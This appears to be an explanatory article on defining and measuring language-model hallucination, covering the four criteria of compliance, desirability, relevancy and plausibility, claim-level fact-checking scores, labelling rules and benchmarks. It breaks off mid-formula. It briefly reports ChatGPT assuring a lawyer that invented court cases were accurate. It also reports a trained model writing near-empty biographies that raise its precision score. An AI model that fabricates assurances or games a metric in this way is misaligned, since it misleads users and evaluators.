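# Criteria for judging whether a language model output is a hallucination

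## What counts as a hallucination, and the four criteria

A hallucination is an output that reads like a good answer but fails a test that a good answer must pass. The most familiar kind is a fluent false statement, such as a chatbot's reference to a journal article that does not exist. Researchers also apply the word to a summary that adds a detail missing from its source, a translation unrelated to the original sentence, and a robot's plan to pick up an object that is not in the room. An output can fail one of these tests and pass another, so a hallucination rate means little without the test used to measure it. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) tries to bring the tests together under four criteria: compliance with hard rules, desirability, relevancy to the task, and plausibility of form.

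### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and computes again. During pre-training, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model so that it gives high probability to the text in a huge collection of existing documents. For an input x and an output s of N tokens, σ₁ to σ_N, Chakraborty and colleagues write the quantity that this training tries to maximise as

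log p(s | x) = Σ log p(σᵢ | x, σᵢ₋ₖ … σᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to N,

where k is the number of earlier tokens that each prediction draws on. Truth does not appear in the formula. A false sentence can score as well as a true one if sentences like it are common in the training text.

Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and on human judgements of which response is better. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes these later stages as a way to close the gap between completing a text and giving users the responses they want. The stages make the output more useful but add no step that checks it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) warns scientists that models present fabricated citations as fluently and confidently as real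 ones. Many assistants can now search the web or run code. This removes some errors but introduces others, because a model can retrieve the right page and still misreport it.

Language models get grammar right far more often than facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to repetition. Rules of spelling and grammar recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn them as patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn little about a birthday that appears once or never. Their theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has just finished pre-training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if every training document is accurate. Models rarely hallucinate about the capitals of countries, which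 appear many times in the data.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were in the requested day-month format, but they were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### From translation errors to fluent falsehoods

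The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means a perception with no external cause. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) recount in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that computer vision researchers used it favourably, for software that filled in detail missing from a blurry image. In language research, it came to mean a fault. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used it in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* for translations "completely untethered from the source material".

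Translation researchers used "hallucination" for drastic errors. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trained systems on deliberately corrupted data. In one of their examples, a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks came out in English as "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by a remark on the privilege of fighting. They call this fluent but unrelated output a detached hallucination. In another, a sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas became repeated phrases about what the US "has been", which they call an oscillatory hallucination. They did not yet require fluency, and counted any severely inadequate translation, "fluent or otherwise", as a hallucination.

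They also used a mechanical test for a third kind, hallucination under perturbation. The test takes a sentence that the system translates reasonably well, adds one common word to the front and has the system translate it again. If the new translation shares almost no wording with the old one, it counts as a hallucination. This happened with 51 of the 100 training sentences that the system had memorised most strongly, compared with one of 100 others picked at random. The test doesn't require a human to judge what the output means, but it detects only hallucinations triggered by a small change to the input. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) still distinguished the translation sense of the term from the one used in summarisation and question answering, and placed hallucinations in translation at the extreme end of translation errors.

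In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any words, even a single one, that the input document does not support. Three trained annotators marked up each of the one-sentence summaries, which four models and the original journalists had written for 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary of it began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", and another's introduced a "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues call the error about Khan intrinsic, because the model mixed up material in the article. They call "Nigel" extrinsic, because the name does not appear in the article.

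Extrinsic additions can be true. The article did not give the year of the election, but a model and the journalist who wrote the published summary both correctly added 2016. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and are willing to accept it because they think a good summary may draw on background knowledge. This made little difference for the models they tested, since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That figure is for 2020 systems, though, and even among those, the pre-trained ones had the highest share of true additions.

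Ji and colleagues extended the term from summarisation to text generation in general, defining hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They also defined the two types slightly differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the source contains nothing about China, the addition is extrinsic. Some cases change type under these definitions. Maynez and colleagues class "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because its words come from the article, but they object only that the article does not confirm it, which would make it extrinsic under the later wording.

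Because a chatbot often has no source document, Huang and colleagues sorted hallucinations into two new categories, factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied context or the output's own reasoning. In one of their examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true but still counts as a hallucination. So does a solution to an equation that correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then gives x = 3.

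By 2025 the narrower sense of a confident falsehood was common, and Kalai and colleagues adopted it. They also gave the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" another meaning. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt. For example, in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Extrinsic hallucinations contradict the training data or external reality, so a true addition such as "2016" is not a hallucination under this definition. They also mention a common rival definition, under which a hallucination is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Comparing figures for "extrinsic hallucination" across papers therefore requires checking which meaning each paper uses.

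### References and claims

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of reference, meaning the document, answer, database or environment state against which someone checks an output. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher, whose reference is the passage, might call that a hallucination, while a researcher on open-ended question answering, whose reference is the world, might not.

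An answer can mix true and false statements, so a checker may first break it into atomic claims, each carrying a single piece of information. Liu and colleagues give the example of an invented earnings report in which a company's revenue is $2.1 billion and analysts expected $2.3 billion. A model's summary gives the correct revenue but also includes the false claim that the company beat expectations. Under their definition, one false claim makes the whole output a hallucination. If the reference doesn't show whether a claim is true or false, they label it unknown and do not count it as a hallucination.

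An output is faithful if the supplied reference supports every claim in it. It is factually correct if no claim in it contradicts the reference or is false of the world. Adding "2016" makes the London summary unfaithful but not factually incorrect. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in its source is faithful but factually incorrect. Ji and colleagues point out that some authors treat the source as the facts to check against, which makes the two properties hard to tell apart.

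For an agent, a model that takes actions as well as writing text, the reference can be the state of its surroundings. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to press the "Submit" button on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The agent says it will click "Submit" and tries to, acting on the false claim that the page has such a button.

### A definition that covers plans and actions

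Chakraborty and colleagues study foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, in settings such as robotics and self-driving cars, where the output is a decision. They reviewed definitions of hallucination from question answering, information retrieval and image captioning, and found that these share the idea that an output may sound coherent, but either it or the reasoning behind it is incorrect. They thought this did not cover everything that researchers on decision-making had been calling hallucination. Those researchers had reported models that misjudged what a robot could do, gave unreasonable plans with high confidence, or sent a robot to places that did not exist.

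Some of these are ordinary factual errors about a robot's surroundings, and a definition built for question answering could cover them. The harder cases, unlike a question about a date, have no single right answer. Some routes for fetching a cup are impossible or wasteful, but many are fine, and comparing a robot's route with one stored answer would reject most of the good ones.

Their own definition has three parts: an output, a deployment scenario and a set of metrics. The deployment scenario describes the setting in which the model has to work. It can contain a list of constraints, a loose account of the behaviour that the developer wants, a set of relevant topics, or any combination of these. The metrics then score the output against it. A hallucination is an output that breaks the constraints, departs from the desired behaviour or has nothing at all to do with the task, yet whose form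 "could be deemed syntactically plausible". (The wording leaves it unclear whether an implausible output can qualify.)

The metrics measure four things. Compliance is whether an output meets every hard constraint, meaning every condition that must hold. Desirability is how well it meets soft constraints, which can be met to varying degrees, as measured by a cost or a reward. Relevancy is whether its content stays within the topics the task calls for. Plausibility is how closely its form resembles known good samples, as scored by a critic function. Chakraborty and colleagues spell out the criteria for two tasks that produce descriptions or answers and two that produce decisions: planning, in which the model chooses a series of sub-tasks, and control, in which it chooses the next action.

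| Criterion | Question answering | Image captioning | Planning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Answer agrees with the facts in a database | Every object mentioned is in the image | Every sub-task is feasible | The action is possible to perform |
| Desirability | Tone is informative | Descriptions of inappropriate images are censored | Plan earns the highest expected reward | Actions complete the plan efficiently |
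| Relevancy | No references to unrelated topics | No embellishments that nobody can confirm | No added steps that stray from the goal | No added actions that stray from the goal |
| Plausibility | Well formed and believable | Well formed and believable | Looks like a reasonable attempt at the goal | Looks like a reasonable attempt at the goal |

One output can fail more than one criterion. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a model's description of a photograph of food on a table. The model listed a drink that was not in the photograph, which fails compliance because the photograph is the reference. It also said the table was neatly arranged, "showcasing the different food items in an appetizing manner". This praise fails relevancy because, although it may not be false, nobody can check it against the photograph.

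An output can also fail only the relevancy criterion. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and the model adds a song to play while cooking, the instructions may all be correct and the tone appropriate. The developer decides which topics belong to the task, and so whether the song is irrelevant.

Compliance covers more than factual accuracy, as a driving example shows. A model has to take a car to a petrol station. It picks one that has closed, plots a route against the direction of traffic, and then reports pedestrians who are not there, which causes a wrong control action. The closed station and the imaginary pedestrians are false claims about the world, which a fact-checker with the right data would catch. The road on the route may well exist, but driving along it in that direction breaks a traffic rule. A developer who lists traffic law among the hard constraints can treat all three errors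 as failures of compliance. The same applies to robot programs in another cited study that contained a command to pick up an object when the robot was already holding one.

The desirability criterion takes "hallucination" furthest from its ordinary meaning. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that, for a robot arm, the hard constraint could be the set of actions the arm can perform, and the desired behaviour could be to finish in as few actions as possible. A plan that takes thirty moves where ten would do then meets the constraint but is undesirable. Many people would call such a plan clumsy rather than a hallucination, and Liu and colleagues would class it as a planning error.

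Developers need not define all four criteria, and they can choose the measurements. They can also test compliance without a stored truth. Some methods sample several answers to the same question and look for contradictions, since contradictory answers cannot all be right. Chakraborty and colleagues count this as a compliance test in which each answer is checked against the others, but a model that repeats the same mistake every time will pass. Because developers make these choices, the definition cannot classify any output until somebody specifies the scenario, and two developers with different lists of constraints can label the same output differently.

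### Why plausibility is a different kind of criterion

A low score for compliance, desirability or relevancy counts against an output. A high score for plausibility does not count in its favour in the same way, because plausibility concerns phrasing and structure, not content. If the content is bad, high plausibility makes the problem worse. Chakraborty and colleagues write that a more realistic output has "a greater chance of deceiving the user into trusting the model".

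The two failed translations show the difference. Anyone who reads English can see that the pizza sentence is wrong, because it repeats itself. The sentence about blood and the wheel of history is odd but well formed, and only a reader who compares it with the German will know that it has nothing to do with the original. Both translations are useless, but readers are more likely to miss the error in the fluent one.

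Chakraborty and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what plausibility covers. Their formal wording limits it to syntax, but elsewhere they describe it as how believable an output is to a critic. A plan's believability depends partly on its content, since its steps have to look as if they lead to the goal. The syntax-only reading is more useful because it keeps a score for form from being mistaken for a score for substance.

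They also cite a New York court case in which a lawyer used ChatGPT to write a brief that referred to nonexistent cases. The lawyer said ChatGPT had generated assurances that its output was accurate. Checking court records shows that invented cases fail the compliance criterion. But they can still be on topic and have the form of real citations, so a reader who judges by those two things has no reason to check.

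## Checking claims against a source of truth

For factual text, the usual hard constraint is that no claim may conflict with a trusted reference. This is easy to apply to a one-word answer, but longer text is rarely all right or all wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Checkers therefore extract the individual claims, look for evidence about each one, label the claim and count the labels.

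### From an answer to a score

Suppose a user asks about Marie Curie and a model replies: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She cycled to her laboratory every morning, and she died in Paris in 1934. She shines like a lighthouse for young scientists."

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets out a procedure that researchers still use for scoring such a reply. A language model processes the reply one sentence at a time, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context, so that it can replace "she" with "Marie Curie". It extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. It leaves out the comparison with a lighthouse because nobody can verify it.

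The program then enters each claim into Google Search and collects up to ten results. A claim is supported if the results back up every part of it, contradicted if they conflict with at least one part, and inconclusive if they leave some part unsettled. The Curie reply might come out like this:

| Claim | Search results | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 | Same place and year | Supported |
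| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Same prize and year | Supported |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Same prize and year | Supported |
| She cycled to her laboratory every morning | No mention of a daily ride | Inconclusive |
| She died in Paris in 1934 | Died in 1934 at a sanatorium in the French Alps | Contradicted |

For scoring, VeriScore merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". If T is the number of claims and S the number of supported ones, precision is

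P = S/T = 3/5 = 0.6.

A model could get perfect precision by making one safe claim and stopping. To discourage this, VeriScore also computes recall at a budget K, where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks:

R = min(1, S/K).

If K is 4, the Curie reply has a recall of 3/4, or 0.75. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower one:

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R) = (2 × 0.6 × 0.75)/(0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

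If no claim is supported, the score is zero. A reply that gave only Curie's birthplace and year of birth would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, and would score 0.4.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found an extreme case of this. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with each of five published methods for making models more factual. After training with one method, FAITH, the model wrote biographies so short that they averaged 0.4 supported claims each. These had the highest precision of any version, 0.374, up from 0.351 before training. But recall fell from 0.472 to 0.019, and FAITH came last on F1@K.

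Recall at K is a crude measure of completeness because it counts supported claims without checking whether the user needed them. A true but irrelevant claim counts as much as a relevant one, a problem that the relevancy criterion addresses.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore, the earliest of these three procedures, measures only precision, which is the share of a response's atomic claims that a chosen knowledge source supports. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which came within 2% of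 the human scores.

The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting the first and third assumptions. The second is harder to defend, since a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong cause of death.

Min and colleagues also examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. In seven cases, no sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim, but a page that should have mentioned it did not. One biography listed *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's films, for example, but neither the actress's page nor the film's mentions the other. Annotators had mislabeled three of the other claims, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong.

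SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. It checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can handle more topics. It also rewrites vague claims so they make sense alone, and drops claims it judges irrelevant. VeriScore adopted SAFE's F1@K metric. The choice of K can change a model's score considerably. In results that *HalluLens* (2025) cites, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 but 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64.

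Song and colleagues designed VeriScore because SAFE extracted too many claims. One was "3.2 is a number", and SAFE also split a remark about Longwood House, a museum about Napoleon, into four overlapping claims that began with "Longwood House is a place". Every such claim counts towards the score. Human raters who compared the two procedures' lists of claims preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore also avoids treating fictional statements as false factual claims. It found about two verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies, but only 0.03 in its stories.

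Later researchers have kept the procedure but replaced parts of it. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses GPT-5 to run the checks.

### Why the same answer can get different scores

The score depends on how the checker divides the text into claims. If the checker split Curie's birth and death claims into separate claims about place and year, there would be seven claims, five of them supported, and precision would rise from 0.6 to 0.71 for the same reply.

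Splitting a text into smaller claims can also remove context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. The separate claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" omits the date and the exclusion, so a checker may compare it with the wrong figure. VeriScore keeps the date and exclusion in the population claim, but then one wrong year makes the entire claim unsupported. TriQua attaches the year and the exclusion to the core claim but scores each part separately. If only the year were wrong, VeriScore would give this text one out of two, and TriQua would give it three out of four. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua was slightly more accurate, with scores that differed from human scores by an average of 0.082, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore.

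An unsupported claim may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 176, contradicted nine and left 135 unsettled. The precision of 55% therefore does not mean that 45% of the claims were false. Some unsettled claims were too vague to search for, such as one about "a systematic review" that did not identify the review. For others, the results covered the parts of the claim but not the connection between them.

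Amatya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after two of them labelled 300 claims by hand. When the two agreed on a label, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it tends to underestimate precision.

In the same study, checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the models. Changing K moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same responses. Even with the same settings, two runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the responses. The evidence source and K each affected results more than any of the five training methods did, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers made the same choices.

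### Two rules for labelling an answer

Many benchmarks need a single verdict on the whole answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formalise two rules for reaching one. Let a be an answer, R the reference and c any claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference supports the claim, R ⊭ c that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. A value of 1 marks a hallucination, and each rule gives 0 if no claim meets its condition:

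y_faith(a, R) = 1 if, for at least one claim c, R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if, for at least one claim c, R ⊨ ¬c or c is specific and false

The faithfulness rule fails an answer for any unsupported claim, while the factual-correctness rule fails it only if a claim contradicts the reference or gets a specific detail wrong, such as a date, name or number. The difference shows when the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference contains only the word "Canberra":

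| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Pass | Pass |
| Canberra, where parliament has sat since 1927 | Fail | Pass |
| Canberra, where parliament has sat since 1950 | Fail | Fail |
| Sydney | Fail | Fail |

Parliament did move to Canberra in 1927, but a one-word reference cannot support that date, so the faithfulness rule treats it the same as the false date of 1950.

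Which rule is better depends on the task. If a lawyer asks for a summary of a contract, faithfulness is the right test, because the summary should not include facts from elsewhere, even true ones. For general questions with very short reference answers, the faithfulness rule penalises models for being informative. Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones and found that this happens often enough to matter.

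Factual correctness takes more work to check because the reference may not be enough to judge an answer. Annotators in the study compared each answer with the reference first and could consult outside sources if needed. The factual correctness rule is also lenient about vague claims. For example, the remark that Canberra is a pleasant city would pass because it is not a specific claim, although it would fail the faithfulness rule.

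Both rules can give the wrong result if the reference is wrong. If a dataset gave Australia's capital as Sydney, the correct answer, "Canberra", would fail both. Incorrect reference answers were one reason Google DeepMind created SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 prompts that it says addresses incorrect labels, repeated questions and an uneven choice of topics in OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA.

### What current benchmarks check against

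A model can do well against one reference and badly against another. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combine four tests that draw on different sources of truth. These were the scores of two leading models at the launch in December 2025:

| Test | Task | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Write a long answer using only a supplied document | 69.0% | 62.1% |
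| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | 46.1% | 39.2% |
| Parametric | Answer a short question from memory | 76.4% | 30.6% |
| Search | Answer a question with the help of web search | 83.8% | 73.2% |

Claude's score more than doubled between the memory test and the search test, though the questions also differed. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average, but its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored higher on grounding, at 74.2%. These percentages do not describe everyday use. For example, Cheng and colleagues limited the memory test to questions that five open models had all answered incorrectly.

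The image test turns precision and recall into two pass-or-fail conditions. A response must cover the essential facts on a list that people wrote for each image, and must not contradict that list, the image or common knowledge. One model's description of a mural of the letters A to I covered all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's name as white when it was black. That error would hardly have changed a precision score.

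*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark that tests whether software can find unfaithful sentences in answers based on supplied documents. Some of the documents run to 94,000 characters. Annotators label each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Under the faithfulness rule, both "contradicted" and "not mentioned" sentences count as unfaithful. Hallucinations appear in 35% of the samples, but this is not a typical rate, because Chen and colleagues chose questions on which one model's answer shared little wording with the correct one.

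Rates on other benchmarks can look much lower. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that rate for an unreleased Google model on the factual questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The ratio of 35% to 4.2% doesn't measure how much more reliable one system is than another, because the two rates come from different questions, references and scoring rules.

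### Reference world, view and conflict policy

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who reports hallucinations should first state the reference world, the view and the conflict policy. The reference world determines which claims are true. The view is the part of that world available to the model. The conflict policy determines which source takes priority when sources disagree. Once these are fixed, a checker can label each claim true, false or unknown.

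This resolves the disagreement about Sherlock Holmes. If the passage with his address is the reference world and takes priority over outside knowledge, the claim that he has no real address is false and the answer is a hallucination. If real-world facts take priority, the claim is true. The model's input is the same in both cases and includes the passage.

A false claim is a hallucination even if the model's limited view kept it from checking the claim. In another of their examples, a model with no documents to consult states that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The limited view helps explain the error, and a search tool could remedy it by letting the model see the Nobel records.

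The conflict policy matters most when a user's question contains a mistake. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who places Freedonia on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. A retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from the film *Duck Soup* and has no capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the country has two million people. If retrieved documents take priority over the user's question, the claim about the capital is false. The claim about the population is unknown because the document gives no figure.

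The scheme makes these choices visible, but they are still hard to make. No complete record of the world exists for open questions, so Liu and colleagues suggest a limited and dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The check then measures agreement with the snapshot, including any errors in it. When respectable sources disagree, somebody still has to decide which takes priority. Hedged statements are also hard to check. Liu and colleagues exclude "X is likely true" but would allow a precise claim such as "X is 70% likely", although a single outcome cannot show that 70% was wrong.

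### Testing models in worlds with known facts

When there is no record to check a claim against, researchers can build a small world in which software records every fact. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) does this with simple game maps, chess positions and a Linux computer that an agent operates by typing commands. It tests models with 1,718 questions about these worlds. Some questions are about things the model can currently see, while others require it to remember earlier events, predict what an action will cause, combine several pieces of information or recognise that it cannot know the answer.

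On the game maps, the reference world is the position of every object and door, together with the rules of movement, fire and flooding. The view is a description of the map in words or symbols. Some maps contain signposts with false information, and the conflict policy gives priority to the agent's own observations. In chess, the researchers start from a real puzzle and play 14 random legal moves, so that the model cannot rely on a familiar position. The model receives the board and, in some trials, a one-line record of the position that swaps two of the pieces.

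GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 0.4% of the map questions about things it could see and 25.3% of those about causes and effects. In chess, its error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% when it also received the misleading record. Accurate text could also increase errors. On one map, Claude Opus 4.6 made errors on 28.4% of questions without a notice board and 42.0% with a correct one. In the Linux tests, GPT-5.5 had an error rate below 3% in every category except questions whose right answer was "cannot determine", where it gave a definite answer 23.1% of the time. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a single average can hide large differences in error rates.

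The labels in *HalluWorld* are most reliable for chess and the game maps, because software can calculate the right answer. For the Linux tests, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from records of the computer's files and judged whether each had a clear answer, so its mistakes could enter the benchmark. *HalluWorld* uses the word "hallucination" broadly enough to include a model's miscalculation of which squares will flood, which is a false claim about the world but which many people would call a reasoning error.

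### Checking without a reference

Sometimes a developer has no trusted reference, or lacks the resources to search for evidence on every claim. Several of the hallucination detectors that Valjakka and colleagues review instead look for disagreement among a model's answers to the same question, which takes fewer resources. Researchers use reference answers only afterwards, to measure how well the detectors worked.

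A simple measure of self-consistency is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. Semantic entropy takes account of the full spread. The checker groups answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer, and works out the share pᵢ of answers in each group. The entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

which is zero if every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers scatter. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. Its self-consistency is 0.7 and its entropy is about 0.80. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai have an entropy of about 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

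FAITH, the training method that produced very short biographies, uses both measures to estimate whether a model knows an answer and adds the estimate to the prompt. Its developers reported that precision on short questions rose by an average of 1.20 points. Amatya and colleagues measured a gain of 0.33 points in a partial reproduction that left out one stage of the method, so the practical benefit is uncertain.

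The check can also flag correct answers. If the question is "Name a river in France", the answers Seine, Loire and Rhône have high entropy although all three are correct. Differences between answers are a useful warning only when the answers cannot all be true.

The more serious weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its self-consistency is 1 and its entropy is zero. The scores would be the same if it had answered "Canberra" every time, because the formula uses only the shares of the answers. Taking more samples does not help if the model keeps repeating the mistake, which is likely when the mistake is a popular misconception that appears often in the training text. TruthfulQA, one of the question sets that Valjakka and colleagues use, consists of questions that invite such misconceptions.

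We can tell whether a consistent model is also correct only by comparing its answers with known correct answers. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models answer easy questions correctly every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4%.

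## Checking instructions, plans and actions against rules

Many hard constraints are limits on what a model may write or do, rather than facts that anyone could look up. For example, a user may want an answer in under 100 words, a robot hand may be able to hold only one block, and a coding agent can import only software packages that exist. To check such a constraint, a developer needs a written rule and a record of what the model wrote or did.

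Researchers disagree about whether breaking an instruction is a hallucination. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes answers with the wrong format, length, subject or tone in its list of hallucination types. Liu and colleagues use a category separate from hallucination for cases where an agent interprets its surroundings correctly but doesn't act on its goal. The checking methods are the same under either view.

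### Instructions that a program can test

The simplest check is a short program. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, has 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that code can test. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that a word counter is enough to check a 400-word limit.

Tests become harder when they combine instructions. One prompt in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) requests a short essay on renewable energy. It must have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, include "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and contain no letter "e" and no word of more than eight letters. The essay cannot even name its topic, because "energy" contains an "e" and "renewable" has nine letters. There is no partial credit. If vⱼ is 1 when the response x meets constraint j and 0 when it does not, the result for k constraints is

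pass(x) = v₁(x) × v₂(x) × … × vₖ(x),

so a single failure makes the whole product zero.

The best models now score close to 100% on IFEval. A later benchmark, IFBench, added 58 new types of constraint, and *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads up to three of these across conversations in which the user writes four to ten messages. The final response must meet them all. *ComplexIF* includes only tasks for which a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, so a low score does not mean that the tasks are impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 14 models, passing 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The comparison left out the newest models, so the current best may be higher.

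The number of constraints mattered more than the length of the conversation. With three constraints, most models passed about a third as often as with one. Models did no worse in conversations of ten user messages than in conversations of four, and they broke early instructions no more often than recent ones. This suggests that the models could remember the constraints but had trouble meeting several at once. Letting a model reason before answering helped. Qwen3.5 27B, an open model, scored 22.3% without reasoning and 37.6% with it.

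How well models follow instructions also depends on the type of constraint. *LIFT* (2026) found that every leading model it tested scored near the maximum on document structure and the number of emojis, while scores varied most on lists, tables, code snippets and capitalization.

A program cannot easily check some instructions, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. *ComplexIF* puts such instructions in a second set of tasks and uses judge models to grade the answers. Replacing one judge with another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on this set, which tests rules about meaning, while a different model came first on rules about form.

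Most benchmarks can test only the types of constraint that their designers chose in advance. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a more general checker that breaks any instruction into constraints and expresses them in formal logic. The checker uses a logical solver for the constraints that depend on logic. Researchers had already tried this approach on plans.

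### Finding the step that breaks a plan

Whether a step in a plan is possible depends on the steps before it. *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) checks plans for a standard puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. It uses Z3, a solver that works out whether logical conditions can all be true together.

The language model receives the starting positions, permitted moves and goal, and writes a plan. The solver checks the plan against the rules. If it finds an impossible move, the program adds the faulty opening of the plan to the prompt as a counterexample, and the model tries again. The loop ends when a plan passes.

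Each rule relates the state before a move (1) to the state after it (2). For picking up block b, the main conditions are

table₁(b) ∧ clear₁(b) ∧ ¬hand₁(b) ∧ hand₂(b) ∧ ¬table₂(b) ∧ ¬clear₂(b),

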